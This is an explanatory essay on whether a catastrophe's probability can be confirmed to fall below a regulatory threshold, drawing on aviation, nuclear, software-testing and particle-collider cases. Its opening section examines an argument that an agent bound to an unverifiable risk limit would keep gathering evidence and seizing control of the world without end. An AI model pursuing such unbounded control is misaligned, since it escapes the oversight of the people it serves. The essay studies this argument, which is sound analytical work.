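# Can a catastrophe's probability be confirmed to lie below a threshold?

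## What does "risk below a threshold" mean?

A risk threshold is a stated maximum probability for a defined catastrophe over a defined period. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and dangerous cargo have used such limits for decades, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects a number of them. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

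People set these limits because they want assurance that a catastrophe will almost certainly not happen, but it is unclear whether anyone can have that assurance. Every estimate depends on a model that may be wrong, and no estimate includes dangers that nobody has thought of. If nobody can confirm that a limit has been met, a person, institution or machine with a duty to meet it might demand evidence and control indefinitely. Both problems depend on what the limit means.

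### The event and the period

"One in 10,000" is not yet a limit on anything. Suppose that a catastrophe has a probability of one in 10,000 in any given year, and that this figure stays the same whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of getting through *n* years unharmed is then 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 comes to about 1% over a century, 9.5% over 1,000 years, and 63% over 10,000 years. (Adding up the 10,000 yearly risks would give 100%, which is too high because the sum counts a history with two catastrophes twice.) To keep the total to 1% over 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in a million.

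If the yearly risk of a catastrophe stays constant, however small it is, the catastrophe becomes almost certain over a long enough period. But the total risk can stay low if the yearly risk falls over time. For example, if the risk were 1% in the first century and halved in every century after that, the total would never pass 2%. So a risk below one in 10,000 a year doesn't imply a risk below one in 10,000 over all time.

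Koessler and colleagues conclude that a shorter period calls for a stricter limit, since it covers a smaller share of the overall risk. The period also determines which harms count. They suggest that twelve months might suit an AI company's business cycle, but a biological weapon can take several years to develop, and a twelve-month limit would miss it. The limit can also apply to each hour of use, as in aviation, instead of to a calendar period. If a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight-hour, an aircraft type that logs 50 million hours over its service life has about a 5% chance of suffering it once.

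The event must be defined just as carefully. American launch regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of one in 10,000 for all three combined, roughly the sum of the old limits. A reader who saw only the numbers might think the regulators had relaxed the standard threefold.

Some events are hard to define. In his 2023 essay *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo imagines someone a hundred years ago asking whether humans will be extinct in a thousand years. The questioner never decided whether "extinct" covers futures in which everyone has merged with machines or undergone drastic genetic engineering, even though the word seems clear-cut. A limit on the probability of "extinction" is ambiguous in the same way until someone specifies which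 outcomes count.

### Chance, credence and procedure

Even after the event and the period are fixed, "the risk is below one in a million" can mean at least three things, and different evidence would confirm each.

On what may be called the chance reading, "risk below a threshold" means that a reactor or laboratory has a physical tendency to fail, or a long-run frequency of failure, that is below the limit whatever anyone believes. The natural way to confirm this is to count failures, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains why counting has limits. An observed frequency is evidence about a chance, but it can mislead, since a fair coin can land heads nine times out of ten. If the probability is defined as the frequency in an endless series of trials, then strictly speaking no finite run constrains it. To draw conclusions from a finite run, statisticians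 assume that the trials are independent and alike, which the trials themselves cannot prove.

A reactor's estimated risk depends on whether it is counted among all reactors, reactors of its design or reactors built on coasts, since each class may have a different accident rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many catastrophes could also happen only once. The observed frequency of a one-off event is either 0 or 1, so it can't show whether the event's chance was one in a million. One could say that a single occasion has its own physical tendency, or propensity, but the philosopher Donald Gillies objects that such claims are untestable. A year without a catastrophe is likely whether the chance of one was one in a billion or one in ten.

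On the credence reading, the sentence describes somebody's state of mind. A credence is the probability that a person or agent assigns to a claim on the evidence it has. *Interpretations of "probability"*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the example of someone who flips a coin and slaps it against their wrist. Because the coin has already landed, "50% heads" expresses the person's ignorance and the odds at which they would bet. Two people with different evidence can hold different credences and both report them accurately.

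In one sense this claim is easy to confirm. An engineer with a credence of one in a million in an accident should regard a penny as a fair price for a bet that pays £10,000 if it happens. But betting is an awkward way to measure credence in a catastrophe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that during the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. He could hardly have spent the winnings, so we can infer little about what he believed from his stake. It is better to ask people what price they think is fair than to make them pay it.

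A useful limit on credence needs a standard of quality, because the engineer's confidence alone is not enough. On the most permissive view of credences, a person need only obey the rules of probability and update correctly on new evidence, and such a person can still be sure of something absurd. One possible standard is calibration, which means that about one in ten of the things someone gives a 10% probability should happen. Another is the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle: a rational person who knows the physical chance of an event, and has no better information, adopts that chance as their credence. Both are sensible, but checking calibration at one in a million would take millions of comparable judgements, and Lewis's principle helps only someone who already knows the chance.

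The procedure reading is the one that regulators can enforce. Here "below the limit" means that an agreed method of calculation, correctly applied, produced a number below the limit. For example, under *AC 25.1309-1B*, a US Federal Aviation Administration circular on the safety of aircraft systems, a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable". This means that nobody expects it to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type and, in numerical terms, that its average probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less. The agency may count a result up to three times higher as "on the order of" one in a billion. A calculated figure below that range counts as compliant.

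An auditor can confirm this kind of claim by checking the inputs and repeating the arithmetic. But according to the FAA, meeting the numerical guidelines is "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that an aircraft design complies with the rule. The agency also tells designers to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, however low the calculated probability of that failure, and to make sure that the aircraft survives it.

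Procedures need not include a probability. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers of the most advanced AI systems mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance at which a company must add safeguards. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but they are an imperfect proxy for it, and these thresholds tend to leave out the likelihood of harm.

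Some of the three claims can be true while others are false, even when nobody has lied or miscalculated. Suppose a reactor has an undiscovered crack. For an accident this year, the approved calculation gives a probability of one in ten million, the chief engineer's credence is one in a million, and the physical chance is one in a thousand. The first two figures are below a limit of one in 100,000, and the third is far above it.

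### Ways for an estimate to be wrong

A calculated probability can differ from the truth for several reasons, which a drive to the station can illustrate. A woman has driven there forty times, and from those trips she estimates that if she leaves at eight, she has a 1% chance of missing her train.

Forty trips give only a rough estimate of the average driving time. This is parameter uncertainty, doubt about the numbers that go into the model, and more trips would reduce it. But all forty trips were in ordinary weeks, and tomorrow is the eve of a public holiday, so her whole way of calculating may not fit. This second doubt is model uncertainty, and another forty ordinary trips would not reduce it.

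Her estimate may also be wrong because of what she left out. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, puts this in a separate category, completeness uncertainty, which has two parts. Some omissions are known. For example, she knows that she ignored the chance of a flat tyre, and she could add it. Others are unknown unknowns, ways for the thing to happen that the assessor has not thought of. The railway company moving her train to another station would be one, if that had never occurred to her. Ngo gives the example of a person 200 years ago trying to guess the fastest-moving science of 2023. They could go through every science they knew or could imagine and still never think of computer science.

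Analysts cannot estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has thought of, and the NRC does not ask them to. It relies instead on safety margins, several independent layers of defence, and monitoring the plant once it is running. Leaving at half past seven would protect the woman in a similar way.

She might still want to allow for the possibility that her reasoning is unsound. Suppose she puts the chance of that at one in twenty, and thinks that if it is unsound, she has a one-in-five chance of missing the train. Multiplying the two gives 1%, which brings her total to about 2%. This product is the argument-failure term, which is the chance that a safety argument is unsound times the chance of catastrophe if it is unsound. The idea comes from *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which points out that a risk report can give only the probability of disaster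 assuming its own argument holds.

When people state a credence, some report the figure their model implies, while others adjust that figure for whatever the model may have missed. Ngo thinks this difference causes a good deal of needless argument. He would base the size of the adjustment on the model's track record, such as how many successful predictions it has made. A limit on credence should specify which of the two figures it applies to.

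Her "one in twenty" was a guess, and she may be a poor judge of her own reasoning. Higher-order uncertainty is uncertainty about a probability estimate, about the reliability of that estimate, and so on. Each judgement of reliability needs a further judgement of its own reliability, and this sequence is called the regress of confidence. Ord and colleagues acknowledge the regress in a footnote, where they say that an argument can allow for the failure of one of its parts but cannot fully allow for its own failure, because that would take another argument at a higher level.

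### The argument under examination

According to the argument examined here, an agent told to keep a risk below one in a million would find it harder to stop at that level than the instruction suggests. The instruction sounds like one for a satisficer, which is decision theorists' term for an agent that accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set level. A maximiser, by contrast, always prefers the option with the higher expected score, however small the gain.

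1. Nobody can confirm that the risk is below the limit.
2. An agent that must respect the limit, and cannot confirm that it has done so, must keep trying to confirm it.
3. Trying means gathering more evidence, watching more of the world and controlling more of what happens in it.
4. Therefore the limited goal becomes an unlimited one.

The behaviour in premise 2 is called over-verification, in which an agent keeps checking because it can never be certain that it has achieved its goal.

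Premise 1 needs the chance reading, or the credence reading with a standard of quality, because an auditor can plainly confirm the output of a procedure. The sections "Can testing or past survival confirm a very low risk?" and "Can a scientific argument confirm a very low risk?" test the premise directly. The regress of confidence might make the premise true of every estimate. "If every estimate can be doubted, does the doubting end?" covers that problem. Doubt might also push an estimate over the limit, depending partly on whether the rule uses the average of the plausible values or requires a high level of confidence. "Does doubt about an estimate make the danger larger?" covers this. The historical evidence is in "How have estimates of rare disasters turned out?", and the hardest cases are in "Can a danger without precedent be estimated?"

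"Why might an agent given a risk limit never stop?" covers premise 2, which concerns how an agent's goal is built. "What would let the search for assurance stop?" discusses possible rules under which that premise would fail. Premise 3 is partly historical, since institutions have faced cases where safety could not be proved, and "What have institutions done when safety could not be proved?" covers their responses. The conclusion in 4 stands only if all three premises hold in the same sense of "confirmed". "What remains of a risk threshold that cannot be verified?" discusses what use a limit still has if premise 1 is true.

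## Can testing or past survival confirm a very low risk?

The most direct way to check a limit on a system's physical chance of failure is to run the system many times and count the failures, where the best possible result is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every trial has the same chance *p* of failure, and that no trial affects another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*np*). A clean run can't show that *p* is zero, but it does make large values of *p* implausible. By convention, statisticians reject any value that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

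e^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without failure is about 3/*n*. The 99% bound is about 4.6/*n*. If one failure occurs, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

Confirming a limit of one in a million a year this way would take three million years of operation without an accident from one reactor, or three thousand years from a thousand identical reactors. It would take just as long for a perfectly safe reactor, because the number of reactor-years required depends only on the limit.

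*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the equivalent figures for software. Showing with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 failure-free hours, or about 34 years. Showing that it fails less than once in 100 million hours takes about 34,000 failure-free years. Similarly, American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles, and self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher.

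Testing can confirm less extreme limits. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has to shut the reactor down when something goes wrong. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that 99% confidence in a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand requires about 46,000 failure-free demands, and engineers ran a test of that size on the Sizewell system. Testing becomes difficult when limits are hundreds or thousands of times stricter.

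Testing is even harder when the harm also occurs without the danger under study. In his 1972 essay *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg considered whether a radiation dose of 150 millirems raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent, as a simple extrapolation from high doses would suggest. Mice also mutate without added radiation, so the experimenter must detect a tiny increase over the natural rate. Weinberg put the number of mice required at eight billion for 95% confidence and 195 million for 60%. He called such questions "trans-scientific", meaning that they can be stated in scientific terms but not answered by science. Another of his examples was the chance of a severe reactor accident, since measuring it directly might require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

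The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble future use and that the testers notice every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in the test must be identical to the mix in service, because a single unusual input can expose a fault that the whole test missed. They describe a case in which the developer of a fairly critical program assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly, revealing a fault that no amount of testing without a jammer would have found.

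### Attempts to shorten the test

Aviation has one of the strictest limits in engineering. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. The expected wait for the first failure is 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side, and 114,000 years with ten copies, about the most they thought anyone could usually afford. These figures are minimums, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this would require three times as long without a failure.

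Reliability-growth models fit a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers fix one bug after another, then extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to the six programs in an earlier experiment and found that the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the required level would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find. In one program, the chance of failure per input had dropped from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but by then the remaining bugs would be so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

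Frequent bugs turn up first, so reliability gets harder to improve as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of a command-and-control program that needed 22 times as much testing as its average time between failures when that average was 289 seconds. When the average reached 1,054 seconds, the ratio was 70. They also cite data on large computer systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood points out that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and restart the count from zero.

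Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. In a well-known experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing directly for shared failures brings back the original problem. Suppose each of the three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the risk of one about 300-fold.

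Testing faster than real time helps with some systems. If a system receives one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million-year test shrinks to 16 days. A flight-control computer takes in data ten or more times a second, so tests that take a tenth of a second each can't run faster than real time. Computers have since become much cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. They think the main doubt is then whether the test equipment, and the program that marks each answer right or wrong, can be trusted completely. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can validate, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

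### Adding a belief that the system has no faults

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows that a failure-free record alone supports only a weak prediction. An observer with no earlier opinion about a system who sees it run for *t* hours without failure should give it only a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. To give it an even chance of running for a billion more hours, the observer would need to see a billion hours of failure-free testing.

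But engineers usually do have earlier opinions. They may have checked a simple program line by line and concluded that it probably has no dangerous faults. A program without dangerous faults will never fail dangerously, however long it runs, so if the probability that it has none is 90%, its chance of surviving any period is at least 90%.

A clean test should then raise that figure, by an amount that depends on how often the program would fail if it did have a fault. Nobody knows how often that is, so conservative Bayesian inference assumes the worst. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable answer consistent with those beliefs and the test results. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that the worst case in this problem is that a faulty program has one particular failure probability,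 *q*.

Take a 90% prior belief that the program is fault-free, and *n* trials without failure. Let *x* = (1 − *q*)ⁿ be the chance that a faulty program would pass *n* trials. Before testing, the chance of passing the first *n* is 0.9 + 0.1*x*, and the chance of passing 2*n* is 0.9 + 0.1*x*². So once the program has passed *n*, its chance of passing *n* more is

(0.9 + 0.1*x*²) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*).

The fraction is close to 1 when *x* is near 0, because the test would have exposed such a serious fault, and when *x* is near 1, because such a slight fault will hardly matter in the next *n* trials. It is lowest, at 0.974, when *x* ≈ 0.49 and a faulty program has about an even chance of passing the test. So a 90% prior and *n* failure-free trials support at least 97.4% confidence that the next *n* will also be free of failures, whatever *n* is. When *n* is 1,000, confidence is lowest for a fault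 that causes a failure about once in 1,400 trials.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated how strong the prior must be for other periods and levels of confidence:

| Future trials, as a multiple of past trials | Prior needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
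| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

Testing provides much of the assessor's confidence in a short forecast, but for a long one the assessor must be almost as confident before testing as they hope to be afterwards.

When the prior doubt is small, the same formula puts the worst-case chance of a failure in the next *n* trials at about a quarter of that doubt. To bring that chance below one in a million, the assessor would need to start with a doubt of no more than about four in a million. A limit on each single trial is much easier to meet than a limit over a lifetime of use. With a 90% prior, about 39,000 clean trials bring the worst-case chance of failure on the next trial down to one in a million. An observer with no prior opinion would need about a million.

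The method is conservative only for the claim it was set up to test. Suppose an assessor assumes that a program, if faulty, could have any failure probability from 0 to 1, all equally likely. This assumption is pessimistic before testing, since a faulty program would fail half the time on average. But a few successes rule out most of those possibilities, and the assessor's confidence rises much faster than in the true worst case. Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe conservatism as "relative, not absolute" in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The worst case depends on both the claim and the observations.

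If a system's failures may not be independent, more tests without failure can lower confidence in it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for failures that come in clusters, as when a self-driving car meets sudden bad weather and makes one mistake after another. Suppose the assessor is sure that the system has at least some small failure rate. Even a good system should eventually fail if its failures are independent, so as a run without failures grows, it starts to look more like a long lull in a system whose failures are common but tightly clustered. Unless the assessor was confident enough to begin with, further success eventually lowers their confidence. This does not happen if the system might be fault-free, because a fault-free system would pass any number of tests.

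### Where the prior comes from

The argument now depends on whether the 90% confidence is justified. Bishop and colleagues call deciding how much confidence good engineering practice should earn "a separate problem". Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that confidence could come from a company's record of similar products that turned out to be fault-free, or from its knowledge of what share of faults its checks usually catch. Both sources are limited because nobody can be sure an earlier product had no faults. People know at most that it ran for a long time without showing any.

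Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for the first kind of evidence. If a method has succeeded on all *n* of its past projects, and the observer started with no opinion of it, the chance that it will succeed on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Twenty successes give about 95%, a useful prior for a modest claim. But as with the rule of three, a very low risk requires a very large number of successes. The company would need about 250,000 successful projects to reduce the chance of failure on the next one to four in a million.

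In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) propose that aircraft certification already works in this way implicitly. On their account, the dozens of required checks raise confidence that the software has no faults, and flight experience supplies the remaining evidence. They wanted to ask certifiers how many out of 100 approved systems they would expect ever to fail because of a given kind of flaw. The answers would put a number on the prior, though it would still be a judgement. Such judgements have a mixed record. Airliners have a good safety record, but the first Ariane 5 rocket had a control system that was certain to fail on that flight, and the failure destroyed the rocket.

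Small doubts about the prior can push the upper bound on a risk far above a very strict limit. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, imagine an assessor who is 99% sure that an aircraft's chance of an accident is at most one in a billion per flight, but thinks it could be as high as one in a thousand if that claim is wrong. The assessor's upper bound for the next flight is then about one in 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt, so making the original claim ten times stricter would barely lower the bound.

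In practice, regulators can ask for less at the start. Rushby and colleagues point out that an aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more in its lifetime but only about a thousand before certification. That is too few to predict the whole lifetime, but a regulator only needs confidence in the first six months of a small fleet. If those months go well, they become evidence for the next six. Bishop and colleagues apply the same idea to self-driving vehicles. With a prior of about 92%, a year without a mishap in a fixed fleet gives 95% confidence in the next five years. If a factory keeps adding vehicles at a steady rate, the same record covers only about another year and a half, because the growing fleet takes less time to drive five times its first-year mileage. Engineers are still developing these methods, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical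 Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes several recent extensions.

This gradual approach works because society can survive a crash and ground the fleet. It offers much less protection against a catastrophe that would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

### Events that nobody can repeat

The risk of human extinction can't be measured by repeated trials, but humanity's long survival is evidence about how large it is. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years to conclude that the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000.

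This is the rule of three with different levels of confidence. If the yearly risk had been one in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been less than one in a million, and at one in 87,000 it would have been about 10%. The usual 5% standard gives a bound of about one in 67,000. The longer history of the genus *Homo* lowers the "probably below" bound from one in 87,000 to one in 870,000, still slightly above one in a million.

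The calculation treats the yearly risk as constant. If the risk varied, survival limits only the total risk over the whole period, and we can infer little from that total about the risk in any particular century. If the risk had been negligible for almost all of human history and then 1% a year for the last hundred years, humanity would still have had a 37% chance of reaching the present, so its survival would not be very surprising.

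A record of past survival can also mislead because only survivors are there to examine it. This is called an observation selection effect. If a thousand inhabited planets were so dangerous that 999 of their populations died out within 200,000 years, the people on the last planet would look back on 200,000 quiet years, just as they would if their planet were safe. A safety report on a particle collider overlooked this effect. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the missing part of the record an "anthropic shadow" and argued that people who ignore it will underestimate the risk of catastrophes that destroy their observers.

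But survivors can still learn from surviving. Suppose a patient is equally likely to receive two anaesthetics, one of which kills 90% of patients and the other 1%. If she wakes up, the chance that she had the dangerous one falls from 50% to about 9%. Waking up is good evidence that she had the safer drug, even though she could not have observed her own death. The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), rejects the claim that the anthropic shadow biases estimates from the historical record.

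The dispute is over whether the existence of observers counts as evidence. The patient's own survival clearly does, because she knew beforehand that she might not wake up. Nobody was in that position before human history began. If one takes the existence of observers as given, a past without catastrophe is guaranteed and shows nothing about the risk. But if one treats their existence as something that might not have happened, such a past favours a low risk, just as waking up does for the patient.

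Evidence about timing partly avoids the problem. If planets were destroyed often, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because later ones would be less likely to produce observers before being destroyed. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's fairly late formation to argue that disasters which would destroy a planet strike less than once in a billion years. A similar argument might apply to the age of a species, because if the risk of extinction were high, most people would live soon after their species began. That argument fails if a species needs about 200,000 years before any of its members can ask about their risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think survivorship bias is unlikely to affect their bounds. They also compare the bounds with the extinction rates of other mammals, which is useful because humans can observe the extinction of other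 species.

Even if they are right, the bound covers only dangers that were present throughout those 200,000 years, not newer ones that people have created, such as nuclear weapons. Those have existed since 1945, and 81 years without a nuclear exchange give a 95% upper bound of about 3.7% on the annual probability of one.

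## Can a scientific argument confirm a very low risk?

When a danger is too new to have a record, people have to judge it by argument. Before a laboratory switches on a new kind of machine, for instance, physicists may calculate from established theory that the chance of disaster is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues argue that someone who reads that figure should often give the disaster a much higher probability.

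### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Call the catastrophe X, and let A stand for the claim that the report's argument is sound. The report gives P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true, but anyone deciding whether to switch on the machine needs P(X), the overall probability. A standard rule connects the two:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The last product is the argument-failure term. Suppose the argument looks very solid, and a reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand. The reader also thinks the catastrophe is unlikely even if there is a flaw, and puts that chance at one in a thousand too. Then

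P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The resulting probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the argument-failure term. If the physicists refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, or even proved from their assumptions that the catastrophe was impossible, the reader's estimate would still be about one in a million. Adding one in a million to an everyday risk, such as 10%, makes no practical difference.

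Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument can lower an ordinary risk estimate as well as raise it, since an unsound argument may have overstated the risk. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Learning that the catastrophe was impossible would lower it by only one in a billion, while learning that the argument was worthless could raise it by thousands of times that amount. Similarly, doubt would lower an estimate very close to 100%, because it has almost no room to rise.

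The reader's figure therefore depends mainly on two numbers that the report does not contain. There is some evidence about one of them, the chance that a scientific argument has a serious flaw.

### How often scientific arguments go wrong

Retractions give a rough idea of how often scientific papers are seriously wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which found that journals had retracted about 63 of every million papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. The analysts estimated that the rate would be between one and ten in a thousand if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat these rates as a minimum, because a paper can be seriously wrong without being retracted. They add that the hard sciences may be less prone to error than applied ones.

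For a closer estimate, they divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To find out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts from a theory of gravity. The astronomer then builds a model, deciding which planets to include and whether the asteroid's inner structure matters, and finally does the sums. The argument is sound only if nothing goes wrong at any of these stages:

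P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C),

where T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes, although it fails for electrons in an atom.

Calculation errors are the easiest to count. Hospital studies suggest that 1–2% of drug-chart entries give the wrong dose, even though a patient's life may depend on the right one. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are better by many orders of magnitude, and suggest that they make one mistake per thousand simple calculations. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly of rounding or copying. Software can also contain undetected mistakes. A search routine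 in the standard Java library had a bug that appeared only with very long lists, and nobody found it for nine years.

Many such errors are harmless, though. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the risk figures for a particle collider and accidentally doubled one of them. The error did not affect his argument, and he corrected it in 2015 after a reader queried the figure. General error rates overstate P(not A) if they include errors like this, which do not change the conclusion.

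For models and theories, Ord and colleagues offer historical cases instead of rates. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out reactions of lithium-7 in the bomb that supplied a large part of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

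Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is their example of a failed theory. He calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. He left out heat from radioactivity, which was unknown at the time, and checking his arithmetic could not have revealed the omission.

These cases show that capable physicists can be badly wrong, even with lives at stake, but not how often. Any number given to P(T) or P(M|T) is still a judgement.

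### The argument for Brookhaven's collider

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that the collisions might destroy the Earth. At the laboratory's request, Jaffe, Busza and two other physicists assessed the danger in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000).

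One fear was that the collider would create a black hole, but the reviewers found that gravity in the collisions would be far too weak. Another was that it would disturb the vacuum. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and a violent enough collision might shift it to a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The reviewers focused mainly on strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract and absorb nuclei until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter.

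Theory suggested that all of this was very unlikely, but the reviewers also looked for evidence less dependent on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding for billions of years. In 1983, Hut and Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had taken place in the part of the universe from which the effects could have reached us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ more. Since none of the natural collisions had destroyed the vacuum, the reviewers put the chance that RHIC would do so at no more than 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

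The Moon might have survived even if RHIC could make dangerous strangelets. Its survival was the obvious evidence for safety, because cosmic rays have hit it for billions of years with no atmosphere to shield it. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up in its next collision, whereas a head-on collision between two nuclei at RHIC could leave a strangelet almost at rest.

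Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this gap by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Any slow strangelets from those collisions would eventually become part of new stars and then consume them, in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. From this limit, Dar and colleagues calculated that each RHIC collision had less than a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of producing a dangerous strangelet. With 20 billion collisions a year, the yearly risk would be below 2 × 10⁻⁹.

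This figure is an upper limit, and the true risk may well be zero. But Dar and colleagues overstated what it proved when they wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If the yearly risk equalled the limit, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. Kent also multiplied the limit for RHIC's planned ten years by a world population of six billion, which gives up to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorised the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people.

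The argument is also long. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in it. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the limit. The argument-failure term would stay below the limit only if the chance of catastrophe, given such an error, were below about seven in ten million a year.

Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, pointed out that one step requires the strangelets to survive long enough to end up in a star. If they lasted more than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, those made in space would disappear before doing visible damage, while one made at RHIC could still destroy the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that unlikely assumptions of this kind would make both the lunar and the supernova limits useless, and said that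 they ultimately relied on the theoretical arguments.

Kent concluded from this that, in general, establishing a limit on a risk requires at least the same level of confidence in every assumption behind it. That is stricter than the total-probability formula requires, because a catastrophe may be unlikely even if an assumption is false. But it explains why a very small limit is hard to support. The limit also depends on the machine. Cosmic rays energetic enough to match the heavy-ion collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider are rarer, and Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin there would be about 53,000 times smaller. That leaves a limit of only about one in 10,000 a year, and they recommended looking for a better argument.

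### A flaw that went unnoticed for five years

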